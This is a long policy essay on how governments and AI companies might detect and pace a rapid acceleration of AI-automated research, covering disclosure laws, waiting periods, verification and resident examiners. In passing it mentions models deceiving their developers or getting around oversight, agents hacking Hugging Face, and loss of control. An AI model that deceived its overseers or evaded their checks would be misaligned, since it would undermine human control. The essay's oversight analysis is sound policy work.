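The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes "AI Self-improvement" as a tracked category. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is instead based on the resulting pace of progress. If such an assistant doubled each researcher's effective labour, Cotra's formula would make overall progress only about 28 per cent faster, so OpenAI could reach High long before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

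High is also hard to check from outside. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September sounds a lot like such an assistant, but the definition of High includes no number that would show whether the intern is good enough.

The framework's next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that speed kept up for several months. Three months at that speed would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, so by the second test the company could declare the level only after much of the change had happened.

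Google DeepMind has two levels for machine-learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation. The documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. This fits Google DeepMind's finding in October that its progress had not significantly sped up. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google DeepMind reports reaching either level by the end of 2027 at roughly 31 per cent. That forecast depends on the company's judgement as well as its technology, because it is about what the company will report.

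Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much AI helps their staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has said what values would lead it to limit automation. Outsiders who see the figures rise therefore can't tell at what level either company would become concerned.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly addressing developers' internal use of their own models. As Chan and colleagues note, large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule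 they specify.

This gives one government a regular, confidential view of internal models. But the company decides how to make the assessments, and the law does not require it to report the share of research AI does, the pace of algorithmic progress or the division of computing power. A doubling of the pace would not count as a "critical safety incident", which a company must report within 15 days. That term covers only events such as deaths, theft of a model that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model like Model 2 might never need one.

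New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline helps once something has gone wrong, but it does little to reveal an acceleration that has not yet caused an incident.

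Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for serious risks. Signatories also agree to assess risks throughout a model's development and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time they put the model on the European market.

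A model that is never put on the market may be exempt from that last duty. The AI Act's introductory text excludes a company's own model from the rules for marketed models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI system that helps to build the company's next commercial model is "essential" to a product. Until regulators or courts settle this, a company has some room to leave its best research system out of the reports.

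The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. This could give lawmakers the material METR saw but could not publish. They would have only a single set of records from one company, however. To notice the next change of pace, someone in government would need comparable figures from Anthropic and the other companies a few months later.

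## What institutions could prepare before a fast phase

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), so the first will come at least 17 months after the law was signed. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a fully automated research workforce takes about as long to make AI progress ten times faster.

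If a state passes a law providing for auditors before AI research accelerates, they may be in place in plenty of time, because AI does not yet do all the research. If the state waits for proof of an acceleration before passing the law, the auditors will probably arrive too late.

### How long laws take

The table compares four American measures. The White House accord is a set of voluntary promises by six companies, and the other three are state laws. The last column shows how much AI software would improve during the delay if the 17-month example began on the day of the agreement.

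| Measure | Agreed | Takes effect | Delay | Software improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.6-fold |
| White House accord: safety teams and auditors | September 2026 | end of December 2026 | 3 months | 1.6-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 13-fold |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 17 months or more | about 500-fold |

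These delays do not include the time legislators spend drafting and negotiating. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

Governments can move faster when they already have the legal power to act. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But export rules control who gets a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

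### Why practice in the slow phase may not be enough

Years of gradual progress would let regulators train staff, agree on standard reports and learn from small failures. Some of those lessons would no longer apply as AI took over more of the research. Engineers who still do part of the work can notice a strange result and explain it to an inspector, but Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find such problems.

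Review procedures could also become too slow. Suppose a regulator takes 60 days to assess a company's model. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the company's software will be about 1.4 times as good by the end of the review. If it doubles every two weeks, the software will be almost 20 times as good, and the regulator will have approved an obsolete model.

Checks on power are even harder to test in advance. Chan and colleagues point out that courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A slow phase in which everyone has similar AI systems gives no evidence of what would happen if one of those systems pulled far ahead.

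Better AI could help to solve some of these problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that some decisions would come too early to leave to future AI systems and would be hard to reverse. A government could ask a later system to design a better tax code, but by then it might be too late to decide who should control that system.

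Many safeguards also take years to build. Governments have to license auditors, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, and manufacturers have to build vaccine plants. If a treaty relies on features inside AI chips to show how countries use the chips, engineers have to design those features before the chips leave the factory.

### Tools for pacing

*Pacing* AI development means controlling how fast the frontier advances, which could involve slowing it without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to do this. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early count,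 only about 4 per cent of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for instance, does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter understates the danger. He doubts that "security measures", which the signatories want time to develop, could restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

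AI companies need outside help to slow down because they face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each would fall behind by slowing down alone. If they agreed to slow down together, they could also run into antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. A law that applied to all of them would solve both problems within one country.

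On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

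The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend it.

### How a waiting period would work

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a stricter version. The company sends an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, staff may use the model only for safety testing. The period could start at ten days and grow to ninety, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models.

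A company might try to avoid the required wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing every new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up until the rule applies. The rule would still miss some improvements, because a hash covers only a model's weights. In Weco's AIDE² experiment, agents improved the software around a model without training a new one, so the rule would not have delayed them.

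Emergencies need an exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another model that could stop it, annawang would let the auditor approve early use for that incident alone. A separate body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

Making researchers wait to use new models would slow research most when progress is fastest. Suppose they have to use a model that is 60 days old. If AI's help to researchers doubles every year, the old model is about 89 per cent as helpful as the newest one. If it doubles every four months, close to the rate implied by staff estimates at Anthropic in 2026, the old model is 71 per cent as helpful. If it doubles every month, the old model is a quarter as helpful.

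If every significantly better model had to wait 60 days before it could help develop the next one, each generation would take at least 60 days. This would rule out a literal singularity, in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time, but progress could still be extremely fast.

### How much time it would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which used its model of an AI takeoff to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

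| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The 60- to 90-day rule would delay superintelligence by more than the length of one wait, because several generations of AI models would each have to wait. The delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

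Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

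Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei hoped in an earlier essay that pacing would add "an extra year or two", whereas a 60-day wait adds about four months.

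Researchers could use those four months to test a model before it helps build its successor, and to fix problems that would otherwise spread. But the wait would be too short if safety research needs many more years, as Lifland believes.

### Delayed benefits

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes the opposite objection. AI progress depends on investment, and investment depends on momentum. If a pause scared investors away, an AI winter could follow and the world might never get the benefits of superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

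This objection is stronger against a long pause than against a waiting period. Amodei's rule would stop a company from using its new model to improve AI, but the company could still sell it, and a hospital or drug developer could use it from the first day. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a 14-day wait is much less of a burden than a 90-day one.

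If a cure depends on a future AI system, delaying that system by even four months means some patients will die in the meantime. The argument for delay is that a serious failure could also kill people, and could set back the same medical research for much longer.

### Rivals and verification

Foreign competitors could continue their work during a national waiting period. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. The United States could therefore keep some of its lead through the proposed wait, but not through years of slowing down alone.

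Amodei opposes a pause partly because the United States has only a short lead over China, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would also tighten export controls to slow China. Lifland, citing the same short lead, wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race.

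Racing ahead is also risky. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to dominance through AI would tempt its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking a training run or even attacking a data centre. They think this threat could deter every side from seeking such dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear war. This deterrence would be fragile during a fast acceleration, because a rival that saw its last chance to stop the project disappearing within weeks would have little time to check whether its fears were justified.

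An agreement to slow down would need verification. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic expect this to be harder than in traditional arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can serve customers or run AI research, so a count would not show which they were being used for.

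How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, so someone would have to judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI R&D. Inspectors could measure computing power more objectively than safety, though they would still have to tell research from other work. A cap could also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it, but an exemption would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety research.

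Countries can begin with smaller steps. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early-warning signs, and funding research on verification. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it would not reveal a secret project.

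### Regulatory capture and the abuse of power

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei's September essay, that Anthropic's chief executive was proposing rules for everyone in the AI race while his company was winning it.

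Regulatory capture often works through fixed costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which weakens that version of the objection. But a rule that makes every company hold each better model for 60 days could still benefit the leader by preserving its lead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier of the whole industry, companies that are catching up can skip it, and the delay falls mostly on the leader. Legislators could therefore answer much of the objection by how they define the models that must wait.

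Whether the rules are good is also a separate question from Amodei's motives. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If Karpf is right, Congress should write and enforce the rules with less help from Anthropic.

A government could abuse the power to stop AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written law might let officials slow every company except a favoured one. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have governments decide than leave companies to weigh public risks against their own profits.

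The export-control cases show that the US government can already interrupt frontier AI, with or without a law written for the purpose. A good law could make that power safer by requiring the same published tests for every company, a written reason for each order, quick review by a court, and an expiry date. These protections would cause some delay in an emergency. To limit the delay, the law could let an order take effect immediately but expire after two weeks unless a judge approved it.

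Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this and agrees that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with safety rules. If Congress instead overrode state laws and put little in their place, it could cancel the Illinois audits before they began. Liability alone would not replace the audits, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

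### Auditors and resident examiners

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence created an early form of outside oversight. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. "Morally binding" means no court can enforce the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*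 (2026).

The companies have since agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors will start without a common standard to apply. The companies can also switch to a more agreeable auditor next time. Amodei's proposal would reduce this problem because the government would test models itself or license the organisations that do.

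Even a good yearly audit could miss an acceleration. Auditors who visited at the start of the 17-month example and again a year later would find software about 13 times as good. By their third visit, the tenfold acceleration would be seven months in the past. Amodei's risk assessments would follow each new model instead of a fixed schedule, so they would become more frequent as progress sped up. The assessors would then need far more staff or much better tools.

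Another option is to put examiners inside the companies year-round. Chan and colleagues point to two American models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Amodei similarly wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Parekh traces this idea to bank supervision. An examiner who attends meetings and can read internal messages might learn within days that researchers had stopped checking an AI system's work, while an auditor who relies on a yearly questionnaire might never find out.

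Only a few resident examiners would be needed, but they would have to be very good. A permanent team at each of the six companies, as large as the one METR used at Anthropic (about two and a half full-time staff), would take 15 people in total just to examine the pace of progress. Their cost would be tiny compared with the companies' budgets. Recruiting them would be much harder, because they would have to understand frontier research and be willing to work for a regulator when AI companies would pay them far more.

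Companies reasonably worry that an examiner who moved from one company to another could carry valuable secrets, so the rules would have to restrict what examiners share and whom they work for next. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they supervise, a risk regulators can reduce by rotating examiners.

Giving examiners access does not ensure that they will act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Examiners of AI projects would also need a way to stop a dangerous one, or at least direct contact with someone who could.

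### Adapting to rapid change

Governments also need to prepare for the consequences of an acceleration, because pacing and oversight may fail, or the acceleration may begin in a country that uses neither.

Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI systems. A useful plan would list who can make each decision and what they can do in the first hours. For example, officials could agree with data-centre operators on how to pause a particular AI research project without cutting off hospitals that use the same building. War games can reveal gaps in such a plan, such as two agencies that each expect the other to give the order. Planning takes few resources, but plans go out of date quickly, so agencies would have to rehearse and revise them.

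Governments could also use AI to work faster. If companies submitted forty risk assessments a year instead of four, an AI system could compare them and flag the claims that changed. An agency that bought this system from a company it regulates would have a conflict of interest. The agency could reduce this problem by using systems from several suppliers and testing them on old cases where it knows what went wrong.

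But greater use of AI in government could weaken an important check on leaders. A president who gives an illegal order depends on many people to carry it out, and some may refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how many people a leader needs to cooperate. They suggest that governments require their AI systems to follow the law and publish key information about how those systems should behave. Legislatures and courts could have their own AI tools, and citizens' groups could get timely access to systems that help them detect and challenge abuses.

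An AI system that refuses illegal orders may sometimes refuse a legal one, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Someone must be able to overrule it, but not the leader it was meant to restrain. A court or an independent official could do this, but a legislature would have to give them the authority before the government came to rely on the system.

Biological defence depends more on factories and supplies, because AI speeds up vaccine design more than vaccine manufacturing. Chan and colleagues suggest funding better medical countermeasures. One way is an *advance market commitment*, in which a government promises to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price. This gives manufacturers a reason to invest before an outbreak. The government may pay for factories that stand idle for years, but the factories would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

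### What to do now and what to keep for a trigger

All these preparations could be for a fast phase that never comes. Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that campaigners called for a pause in 2023 to prevent disaster, yet three years later AI was far more capable, humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected catastrophe by 2026, but it is weak evidence about an acceleration driven by automated research, because AI systems did hardly any research in 2023.

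Forecasts of an intelligence explosion may be wrong, so governments should limit what they sacrifice to prepare for one. They can start with measures that would be useful even if progress stayed gradual.

| Measure | Use if progress stays gradual | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and war games | cyberattacks and other crises | now |
| Vaccine factories and medical supplies | natural pandemics | now |
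| Resident examiners | ordinary accidents and security failures | now, at the leading companies |
| Legal limits on government AI | ordinary abuse of power | now |
| Research on verification | future arms control | now |
| Short waiting period | a few more weeks of safety testing | now, if the first trials go well |
| Long waiting periods and caps on research computing | little | at a trigger |
| International pause | little | at a trigger, with verification ready |

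A short waiting period should be among the early measures because it does little harm while progress is slow. Long waits and computing caps, however, would delay useful products even if the danger turned out to be small, and they would give officials more power to abuse.

Governments would have to prepare even the later measures in advance. Anthropic's acceleration began about 13 months before METR published its estimate, and the quickest measures in the first table took another three months to come into effect. These delays add up to about 16 months, almost all of the 17-month example. If a legislature passed a law now that took effect only when regulators saw agreed warning signs, the second delay would nearly disappear. The law could also end the restrictions automatically unless regulators renewed them, so restrictions triggered by a false alarm would last months instead of years.

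Without such a law, the trigger may be a disaster. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks efforts to persuade the federal government are promising only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. But research could accelerate a great deal without causing an incident that severe.

Jurkovic believes that superintelligence may arrive by early 2028 and that waiting for a formal trigger is already a mistake. He argues that most non-technical work on AI safety will not produce benefits within the next six to twelve months, and recommends using that time to press AI companies and the California government for a pause or aggressive pacing. Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which would leave time to train examiners and negotiate verification first. The early measures make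 sense under either forecast, but a government that starts with the slowest of them could still be building its institutions in early 2028.
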